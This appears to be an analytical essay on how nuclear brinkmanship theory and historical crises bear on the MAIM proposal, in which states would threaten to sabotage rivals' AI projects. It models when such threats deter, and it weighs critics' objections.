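Schram disputes Powell's assumption that more force always means more risk, because overwhelming force can end a fight quickly and leave less time for accidents. Schram's model also has two conditions that resemble the minimum and maximum risk discussed here. The defender must be willing to fight if challenged, and the challenger must expect to lose more than it gains by fighting. Greater nuclear risk discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. When neither side values the disputed thing highly, the defender's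 condition is more likely to be the one that fails, so extra risk can cause deterrence to fail. A threatener that created a large risk over a project it only mildly feared could fail to deter its rival for the same reason.

### Whether both sides know the risk

The two conditions assume a single value of q that everyone knows. In practice, the developer acts on its own estimate, while both sides are exposed to the true risk. Suppose the true risk of war is 35 percent, well inside the usable range of the starting case, but every developer thinks it is 10 percent, so all of them carry on. The threatener then loses 61 on average, more than the 40 it would have lost by doing nothing.

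A developer that overestimates the danger may stop even when the true risk is small, which helps the threatener. The threatener therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risk, so the developer has a reason to discount the threatener's claims.

The Cuban missile crisis suggests that estimates of the risk can differ widely even within one government. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, report that Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war at between 0.1 and 1 percent. They reasoned that American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice but to back down. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy thought the chance was 20 percent. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because the junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control, and the leaders had realized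 this only late in the crisis.

In Dixit and colleagues' model, therefore, the leaders do not set the risk. The model has thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis, and the chance of disaster rises each day, whatever the two sides want, until one of them concedes. Neither side knows how bad disaster would be for the other. Those with the most to lose concede early, so if neither side has conceded after several days, each is probably facing a tough opponent. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the risks in the real crisis were "frighteningly high". If they are right, a threatener could not set q to 30 percent and keep it there.

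Experience during a confrontation can mislead the developer too. Suppose it thinks the risk of war per round is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. After five rounds without a war, it should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 to 38 percent. This reasoning is correct, but if the risk really is 10 percent, the developer will fear it less the longer the two sides happen to survive.

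### A prize believed to be decisive

As V grows, the critical risk approaches 100 percent. A developer that values the finished system at nine times what it would lose in a war will stop only if the risk reaches 90 percent. In that case, a threat that leaves something to chance is nearly the same as a threat of certain war and loses most of its advantage over it.

The threatener's stakes would probably rise as well. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence. If L rises from 40 to 80 while W stays at 100, and 60 percent of rivals still carry on, the threatener would rather make a threat that leads to certain war if defied than do nothing. Threats carrying a 90 to 100 percent risk of war then become usable again, but the overall chance of war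 is at least 54 percent. A prize that large should also make more rivals defiant. If the defiant share rises to 90 percent, the threatener's limit falls back to 44 percent, below the 90 percent needed, and no threat is worth making.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* presents a more extreme case, in which states in a winner-takes-all race regard losing as worse than mutual destruction. Under the formula, stopping is then worse for the developer than war, so its critical risk exceeds 100 percent and no threat of war can make it stop. Probably few governments would prefer the destruction of their cities to second place in AI.

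The threat can fail even against a less extreme developer that is not convinced the prize is decisive. Suppose the developer in the starting case thinks there is a one in ten chance that the project is worth 630 and otherwise values it at 30. Its average V is then 90, and its critical risk is about 56 percent, above the 44 percent that the threatener will accept. There may also be no usable range when the stakes are small. If the project is worth 10 to the developer and the threatener would lose 10 if it succeeded, the developer stops once the risk reaches 12.5 percent, but the threatener will accept no more than about 7 percent.

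The threatener therefore wants the developer to think the project is worth little, even though the threatener itself cares a great deal about it. This will be hard to arrange, because a government that is ready to risk war over a rival's AI project gives that rival a strong reason to think the project is valuable.

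## What nuclear crises show about using risk as a threat

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of two governments sharing a risk of nuclear war. In October 1962, American spy planes detected the Soviet Union installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22 and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on October 28. Schelling saw the crisis as a contest in taking risks. In his view, the moves could make sense only if they carried some risk of war without making it certain.

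Several dangerous incidents happened during the crisis that neither leader had ordered. An incident can put pressure on a leader only if he hears of it before he decides, so it matters who knew about each one at the time.

### Three incidents on October 27

Nobody in either capital knew about what may have been the most dangerous incident. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, four Soviet diesel submarines had set out on October 1, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of October 27 one of them, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries while American ships and planes were hunting it. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later described planes passing 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, searchlights, destroyers cutting across the submarine's path, and more than 300 rounds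 of cannon fire.

The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below at once because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

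This account depends on what a few officers remembered decades later. Those who reported the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided the subject in his only public talk about the incident, in 1997, so it is hard to say how close Savitsky came to firing.

The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) points out that the Americans still did not know on October 31, three days after the settlement, when their navy forced another submarine to the surface. The Soviet commanders left the B-59 incident out of their draft report to Moscow and tried to keep it quiet for almost 40 years, so it cannot have influenced either leader. Kennedy knew that something might go wrong at sea, because he had discussed with his advisers how the navy would signal to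 submarines with practice depth charges. He might have been much more cautious about the hunt if the Soviet Union had told him about the nuclear torpedoes, but it kept them secret and so got no bargaining advantage from the danger.

Both governments did learn quickly that Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 over Cuba that day, killing the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy postponed the strike. That evening he sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy had described pressure on the president to fire back and had warned of a chain reaction that would be hard to stop. This is about as close as the crisis came to an explicit threat that leaves something to chance. Khrushchev also had evidence that control was slipping,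 because his officers had fired without his permission.

A second U-2 strayed over Siberia on the same day, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, as standard alert procedures required. Pauly and McDermott, drawing on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, cite this as a case of military routine adding more risk than leaders intended. Kennedy heard about the flight that afternoon and reportedly remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Khrushchev complained in his October 28 letter that Soviet forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The flight evidently worried him, but he accepted the settlement in the same letter, so it does not show whether the flight had changed his mind.

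There were also several false warnings of missile attack. The Americans had hastily set up radars facing south toward Cuba, and these were prone to false alarms.

### Whether the danger or the trade ended the crisis

One reading is that the growing danger produced the settlement. The blockade brought American and Soviet ships close together, and each day added to the chance of an incident. Khrushchev saw this, and on October 26 he wrote to Kennedy that the two of them were pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it, and that the knot might become too tight to undo. Two days later, after the worst day of the crisis, he gave way. On this account, he was less willing than Kennedy to live with the risk.

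The other reading is that both leaders tried to reduce the risk and then made a trade. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. He also promised privately, through his brother, to remove American missiles from Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. His government kept that promise secret for years, which made the outcome look more one-sided than it was.

The timing gives this reading some support. According to notes taken at a meeting of Soviet leaders on October 25, Khrushchev was already willing to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The U-2 incidents came two days later, so they cannot have made him look for a way out, but they may have made him stop bargaining. On October 27 he had publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and the next day he accepted a deal that kept their removal secret.

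The two readings are compatible. Fear of war gave both leaders a reason to settle, and bargaining decided the terms. In Schelling's chess game one player retreats and the other wins, but in Cuba the danger also put pressure on the United States, which had started the blockade. After the U-2 was shot down, Kennedy could have raised the risk further by bombing the missile site, but he offered a concession instead. A side that makes a threat by creating a shared risk may end up making concessions to end that risk.

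Khrushchev may also have retreated because he was weaker. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) argues that the nuclear advantage was useless for coercion and that the American leader whose judgment mattered most recognized this at the most dangerous moment. The conventional advantage is harder to dismiss, because it let the United States threaten to destroy the missiles or invade the island, as well as risk a disaster for both sides.

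### Berlin in 1961

A year earlier, Kennedy had approved plans to use shared risk in Berlin. The Soviet Union wanted Western troops out of West Berlin. The city lay deep inside communist East Germany, and the West could not have held it for long with conventional forces. On October 20, 1961, Kennedy wrote to Lauris Norstad, the American general who commanded NATO's forces. In the letter, which Pauly and McDermott quote, he argued that the Soviets would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, which would make them realize how great the risk of escalation was. The possible actions ranged from conventional air operations to a few nuclear attacks meant to show the will to use such weapons. Kennedy acknowledged that the allies would only partly control what happened next, and that the Soviets might respond with an all-out preemptive attack.

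Kennedy's letter shows that a government took Schelling's idea seriously enough to put it into military instructions, but it is poor evidence that the idea worked, because Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for settling Berlin's status three days before Kennedy wrote it. The Berlin Wall, which East Germany began building in August, had also stopped the refugee flight that had made the dispute so urgent for Khrushchev. American military preparations over the summer may have contributed to his decision, but their effect is hard to separate from the Wall's.

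A week after the letter, American and Soviet tanks faced each other for about 16 hours at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. The Kennedys contacted Moscow through a private channel. The Soviet tanks then pulled back a short distance, and the American tanks did the same. As in Cuba, the leaders ended a visible danger by quietly arranging for both sides to withdraw.

### Whether leaders ever leave things to chance

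Pauly and McDermott sort Schelling's sources of risk into accidents, loss of self-control and loss of control over others. They find a human decision in each, even if a panicking leader or a disobedient subordinate makes it. They would replace Schelling's image of a slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and can choose whether to jump or climb back up.

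Kennedy's response to the loss of the U-2 fits this picture well, and the First World War may fit it too. In the introduction to a roundtable on the article, also titled *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that leaders did not lose control of events in 1914. Germany's chancellor chose to stop trying to prevent the war. B-59 fits less easily, because Savitsky's choice rested on a false belief, and a blocked stairway may have mattered as much as anybody's judgment.

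Schelling's theory leaves room for leaders who keep the final choice. He wrote that the uncertainty must come from outside the threatener's control, but the sources he listed include "imperfection in the machinery of decision". Pauly and McDermott cite research in which angry people took more risks and expected to win, while frightened people became more cautious, so the same incident might prompt one leader to retaliate and another to concede.

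Rivals also may not believe the danger is real. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that leaders tend to think a rival government is more unified and disciplined than it is, so they may mistake an accident for a deliberate move. In the roundtable, the political scientist Joshua Rovner suggests that threats that leave something to chance may neither coerce anyone nor cause escalation. He thinks they even convey a lack of resolve, because a government willing to act would make a clear threat. Pauly and McDermott reply that the net effect is not yet known.

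President Nixon's experience in 1969 supports Rovner. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, so 18 American bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew toward Soviet airspace, turned away at the last minute and circled nearby. The operation risked a nuclear accident. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two planes flew so close together that a classified report called the operation unsafe. But it gained Nixon nothing. The North Vietnamese thought he was a manipulator who was pulling his troops out anyway, and the Soviet ambassador took the performance as a sign that he was not a strong leader.

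Even a rival that believes in the danger may doubt that giving way will end it. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged a British garrison at Fort William Henry and warned that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. These terms deprived Montcalm's allies of the plunder they had expected, and they attacked the British column as it left. Montcalm could not reliably promise safety because, as he had warned, he did not control his allies.

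### What the statistical studies measure

A single crisis can be explained in several ways, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of them. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which states demanded a change and threatened to use force. Some episodes involved more than one threatener, so there were 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. The chapter counts a threat as a success only if the target met all the demands and the threatener did not have to use force.

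Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other states. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. A statistical model that accounted for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors put the chance of success at 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann's earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), also found no advantage for nuclear states. Nuclear states did not seem to take more risks, either. They made some show of force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann think leaders usually avoid brinkmanship because they want to stay in control.

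Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, draws a more favorable conclusion about nuclear weapons from the theory of brinkmanship. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal than its rival will run greater risks in a crisis. A chapter of his later book, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, draws on 52 observations from crises between nuclear-armed states, in which the side with the superior arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

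The two studies address different questions. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not. Kroenig used a long-established database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of those crises contain no coercive threat. For example, in 1964 American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other. Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that other scholars have accepted the database and that his result holds in many different tests.

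In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins criticizes the statistics behind Kroenig's result. Kroenig's data include each pair of states twice, once from each side, so the 52 observations describe only 26 pairs. The superior and inferior sides also differ in so many other ways that the result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Higgins finds that winning a crisis is more consistently linked to having a secure second-strike force than to nuclear superiority.

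These studies do not isolate Schelling's mechanism, because they record what weapons each side had but not how much danger a confrontation created or whether the target noticed it. Sechser and Fuhrmann list about 40 failed threats by nuclear-armed states, but only four were against a target that also had nuclear weapons (three Soviet threats against China and one Indian threat against Pakistan). When the United States threatened Panama in 1989, for example, the two sides faced no shared risk of nuclear disaster. A show of force may also be preparation for an attack, which is different from creating a risk that neither side controls. The Cuban missile crisis is not among the failures, so it presumably counts as a success, without accounting for the US agreement to remove its missiles from Turkey.

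States also choose which crises to enter. A government that fears a dangerous confrontation may give way before anyone makes a threat, so a count of threats would miss the case. Downes and Glaser (2024) point out in *Compelling with the Bomb* that states stay in a crisis or leave it according to their interests and strength, so those that remain as it escalates are likely to be similarly committed and capable. Risk could therefore have a large effect overall but make little visible difference among the states that remain.

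Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states look unsuccessful because they pick harder disputes. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. They also modeled the decision to make a threat together with its outcome, and the results hardly changed. These checks make it less likely that nuclear weapons bring a large hidden advantage, but they examine the effect of having the weapons, not of creating a shared risk.

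There are also very few cases, about 20 nuclear crises by Pauly and McDermott's count, depending on the definition. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald argue that these crises work in different ways, which would explain why the findings change with the choice of cases and methods.

### What carries over to a new kind of dispute

Demanding that a rival stop an AI project already under way is the kind of threat Sechser and Fuhrmann studied. If their data are any guide, such threats usually fail, though so few of the targets had nuclear weapons that the success rates are only a rough starting point. A government trying to improve its chances with shared risk would have to make sure the developer's leaders knew about the danger while they could still respond to it. The torpedo on B-59 could not put pressure on Kennedy because he didn't know about it.

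The threatener would probably have to offer something too. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had protected Cuba from invasion, and a developer would want some comparable gain, perhaps limits on the threatener's own AI work. Both sides would also need a way to check that the other was complying. American planes could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba, but compliance is likely to be harder to check with computing than with missiles.

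Rovner attributes much of the caution in past crises to a special fear of nuclear weapons. Leaders who were willing to use conventional force repeatedly drew back when they saw plans for nuclear war. In a dispute over data centers, the developer's leaders would not start with that fear. They would first have to believe that sabotage could lead to nuclear war through a series of retaliations, which they might find hard to take seriously.

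Russia's war in Ukraine shows how a rival can respond to vague nuclear threats. Before the invasion in 2022, the American government had ruled out sending its own forces because it feared a war with Russia. After the invasion, Western governments sent increasingly powerful weapons in small steps, and officials grew more confident that President Putin was bluffing. Pauly and McDermott warn that such confidence may be misplaced, since Putin himself might not know his limits until somebody crosses them. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein does not think the war is a fair test of Schelling's idea, because Russia made only veiled verbal threats and gave up no control over its weapons. But an AI developer could also advance in steps that each seem too small to be worth a war.

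## How threatening to disable an AI project differs from threatening retaliation

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a state promises to retaliate if a rival attacks it, whereas under MAIM, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described it in March 2025, a state attacks first to stop a rival from finishing an AI system it fears.

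### The ladder from spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the possible hostile actions on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. A state begins with espionage, to find out what its rival is building. It can then move to covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading the computing runs that train an AI model, and from there to open cyberattacks. If those fail, it can strike the data centers or the power plants that serve them. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which the state attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for climbing in stages. The developer gets several chances to back down, and the threatener, which can't predict how well the milder attacks will work, finds out whether it needs the harsher ones.

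Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers. Later statements are weaker. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by Hendrycks and Schmidt, predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says only that threats of sabotage may be a default, and that a stable version would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make preventive war less likely, puts Hendrycks and colleagues' view of that likelihood at the high extreme among the authors it cites.

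There is little public sign that governments already behave this way. In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. About a year later, Mazarr reported in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. According to most accounts he had seen, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. So MAIM is better treated as a forecast and a recommendation than as a description of the present.

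### Sabotage as denial

Most of the ladder is deterrence by denial. An attack that wrecks a training run sets the project back whether or not it frightens anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore says that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution (working out who carried out an attack). A state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. A developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

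Proponents of threatening to disable AI projects compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison fits the logic of denial well, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state that sabotages a project in the United States or China risks a much more dangerous response.

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that neither side attacked the other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first. MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first, over a danger that neither could measure well. In an earlier critique, he and two colleagues at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

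Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for a response, it is visible as it approaches, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will very likely survive the attack, and they will very likely reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and everyone understands all of this beforehand. They think that AI development clearly lacks the trigger, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and that the other three features are doubtful.

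Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They are partly right. A state that sabotages a project is striking first, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker or have forces that can survive a first strike. But it still has to see what its rival is doing, recognize when to act, and carry out an attack that works. The developer also has to understand all this in advance, or it will not be deterred. Four of the seven problems therefore remain even if MAIM relies purely on denial.

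Analysts disagree about how well the attacks would work. Hendrycks and Khoja think leading projects are very exposed, because their data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, most companies' security is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney answer that a developer can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. MIRI expects most sabotage to cause delay. In the tabletop exercises it describes, where players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects slowed down but continued. The sample was small, as MIRI acknowledges, and the players were not governments.

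A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could steal a rival's finished model, which would narrow the rival's lead without damaging anything. This would not help a state that mainly feared the AI escaping control, since there would then be two copies that could escape.

### Where chance comes in

Chance plays the role Schelling described only after the attack. The threatener decides whether to carry out the sabotage but doesn't fully control what follows. The developer might absorb the loss, retaliate in kind or hit something more valuable, and its leaders may not know in advance which they would do. MAIM therefore combines a threat of deliberate attack with a threat that leaves something to chance.

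The threat to disable an AI project is weaker than Schelling's own examples in one respect. His driver is already speeding when he tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun away, so the hitchhiker knows the danger has already begun. A developer facing MAIM can doubt both that the sabotage will come and that it would lead to war. If the developer thinks there is an even chance of sabotage, and a 20 percent chance that sabotage would lead to war, it will put the risk of war at only 10 percent.

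Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that MAIM works only if a project's leaders believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of either sabotage or military escalation. Fear of sabotage is fear that the project will fail, so it deters by denial. Fear of escalation is fear of something much worse than losing the project, and this is the fear that Schelling's theory addresses. They add that leaders will probably have neither fear unless they already think their rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive.

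The two mechanisms also differ in how secrecy affects them. Denial can work in secret, and usually works better that way, because the developer can't repair damage it hasn't noticed. A shared risk of war requires the developer to notice the attack and suspect somebody. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a developer's threat to retaliate is weakest against attacks it cannot trace. This protects a covert saboteur, but it also gives the developer little reason to fear a war over the sabotage, and the developer may not even know that anyone wants it to stop.

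Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution applies to the lower rungs. A threatener that wants to frighten the developer has to give up anonymity and risk a response to its attack. Strikes would unavoidably involve both, and an open cyberattack might. On the top rung, where the targets have nothing to do with AI, the threat becomes one of punishment and deters mainly through the danger of a general war.

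### Who has to act first

The developer can defy the threat just by keeping its computers running, but the threatener has to attack something on another state's territory to carry it out. The threatener therefore has what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid a confrontation, which he thought was often a disadvantage. The developer is like the protesters on the railway tracks, who could leave the driver to decide whether to stop the train.

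Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility is that the fear of escalation that is supposed to stop the developer may stop the threatener first. They note that the United States said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended.

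A developer could try to strengthen this fear by committing to retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that the United States lacks a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI, and recommends commitments to specific responses such as economic sanctions. Such commitments would be easy to believe, but sanctions would hardly deter a government that thought its survival was at stake.

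Once the sabotage has happened, the last clear chance passes to the developer, which must decide how to respond. Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's AI projects in return would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker projects to damage a stronger rival's. The developer would have to threaten something worse, and that threat is harder to believe. If the attacker expects the developer to hold back, it will be less afraid to attack.

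Hendrycks and Khoja deny that the threatener creates the danger. American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They argue that trying to get superintelligence first can therefore count as an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defense. They also think their critics blame MAIM for problems caused by the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke a premature attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

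If this is right, the developer has made the first dangerous move, and the threatener would not be safe if it did nothing. The argument is most convincing when the fear is that the developer will lose control of its AI. A developer that automates its AI research without being able to guarantee the result exposes itself and everyone else to a risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control. This is a shared risk in Schelling's sense, even though the developer isn't using it to demand anything.

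But this makes the threat credible only if the developer knows that the threatener sees things this way. A government that believes its AI is safe and considers training it ordinary business may not imagine that anybody would go to war over it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most of the world currently regards large training runs as legitimate and missile attacks on data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, as they did for nuclear weapons, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That change took decades and two atomic bombings, and the companies' own schedules for automating AI research leave much less time.

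Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that an unrestrained AI race and a regime of sabotage threats would both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they say they cannot determine which would raise it more.

### Whether stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

In 2025 the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers a MAIM attack (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), since either way it loses the program. The developer may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. This objection applies to any threat of pure denial.

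Suppose again that the project is worth 30 to the developer, and that sabotage has a 90 percent chance of ruining it but no chance of causing a war. Carrying on is still worth 3 on average, and stopping is worth nothing, so the developer carries on. If having the project ruined is no worse for the developer than stopping, denial works only when the sabotage is certain to succeed.

Stopping probably doesn't leave a developer exactly as badly off as being sabotaged. A developer that stops can use its computers for something else, whereas one that carries on until the attack has spent the money and may also lose the machines. If a ruined project would leave it a further 5 worse off, it should stop once sabotage has at least an 86 percent chance of working. But carrying on may produce some profitable models before the attack, and stopping may let competitors catch up. The objection therefore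 holds unless sabotage is very reliable.

A risk of war changes the comparison, because a developer that stops voluntarily avoids that risk. In the example with 90 percent reliable sabotage, where a war would cost the developer 70, a risk of war of just over 4 percent is enough to make it stop. More generally, if sabotage has a chance p of ruining the project and a chance r of leading to war, the developer should stop when

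r ≥ (1 − p)V / ((1 − p)V + D).

The earlier figure of about 18 percent, for sabotage with an even chance of success, is one case of this formula.

The threatener must also be willing to go through with it. The limits worked out earlier assumed a threat that it could not take back, but it decides on sabotage only after the developer has refused to stop. At that point it will attack only if doing so leaves it better off than letting the project succeed, which requires

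r < pL / (W − (1 − p)L).

The table shows the results of both formulas for the starting case, in which the threatener loses 40 if the project succeeds and 100 in a war. The figures leave out the loss from a ruined project and assume that the developer knows whether the threatener would act.

| Chance that sabotage ruins the project | Least risk of war that stops the developer | Most risk of war at which the threatener would attack |
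|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 6% |
| 50% | 18% | 25% |
| 90% | 4% | 38% |

With these numbers, the threat can work only if sabotage has at least a 40 percent chance of ruining the project. Below that, stopping the developer would take more risk than the threatener would accept. Sabotage that does no damage is useless as a threat here, because the threatener would be risking war for nothing. It could still frighten the developer, as Schelling thought a small force in Europe could frighten the Soviet Union, but only if the threatener had another reason to carry it out, such as its reputation, or could no longer turn back.

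Again, the more the developer values the project, the higher the risk of war needed to stop it. If the developer values it at 630, even sabotage that works nine times out of ten must carry a 47 percent risk of war. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without algebra, arguing that a delay is too small a penalty to deter a state that hopes for world dominance, so the threatener would have to add punishment, which is more likely to escalate out of control. The essay also mentions that governments often dislike the prospect of losing a huge investment even when the odds are on their side. This favors the threat, because such a government would stop at a lower risk than the formula gives.

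Hendrycks and Khoja answer the equal-cost objection differently, arguing that MAIM would be useful even against a developer that carries on regardless. The developer would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if the threats were tied to the riskiest ones, such as fully automated research. And if it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least learn what kind of rival they faced. These could be real benefits, but they come from slowing and understanding a rival that the threat has failed to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja do expect the threat to stop it in practice, because they think no state would continue whatever the consequences if it anticipated such a response. That expectation relies on the higher rungs of the ladder, and therefore on the danger of war, more than their emphasis on denial suggests.

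### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of coming about and slowing AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying the probabilities of three premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, about 60 percent that China will then attack American AI projects, and about 60 percent that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

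He gives reasons for and against each premise. China watches American AI closely and would probably have months to react, but its nuclear weapons might protect it even from a superintelligent rival. It would run great risks to preserve its sovereignty, but it might prefer to copy American advances, and it would fear escalation. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but hawks might portray any concession as weakness. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might wrongly assume it was bluffing.

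Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. His figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay, and his total of 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. The other 17 percent covers cases in which China's attacks do serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not estimate how many of these cases would end in war, but they would carry most of the danger.

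The estimate may also miss the cases where the threat works best. Delaney mentions that if the American government expected China to attack and expected to give in, it might not race at all, or at least not visibly. China would then not attack, and his second premise would be false even though deterrence had succeeded. He also notes that the premises affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

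The figures are one researcher's judgment, and modest changes to them have a large effect. Raising each probability by ten points brings the overall probability to about 39 percent, and lowering each by ten brings it down to 15 percent. The figures still help show where the proposal might fail. Even if China is sure that American superintelligence would ruin it, Delaney gives only a 36 percent chance that it will attack effectively and that the United States will then give way. Fear of escalation discourages China from attacking, and then discourages the United States from holding out.

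### If nuclear weapons still protect the loser

Fearon disputes Delaney's first premise. As described earlier, he doubts that AI could remove a state's ability to destroy its enemy's cities. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he explains what his view implies for disputes between a state with superior AI and a nuclear-armed state without it.

Before nuclear weapons, he writes, wars between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons turned them into auctions in risk, much like those in Powell's models, though states may also bid by accepting limited nuclear damage. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, so which side cares more matters at least as much as which side is stronger. Advanced AI might bring faster economic growth and better weapons, but it would not stop the weaker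 side from bidding. The United States, for example, has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear program, despite all its advantages over that country.

Fearon also expects AI's military effects to arrive slowly, which strengthens his case against preemptive attacks. Even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, training and many small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

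This suggests an alternative to MAIM. A state that falls behind in AI can leave its rival's project alone and wait to see whether the rival tries to use the finished system against it. If the rival then demands something vital, the state can resist by raising the risk of nuclear war. This threat would be easier to believe than a threat of sabotage because the state would be responding to a demand the rival had actually made.

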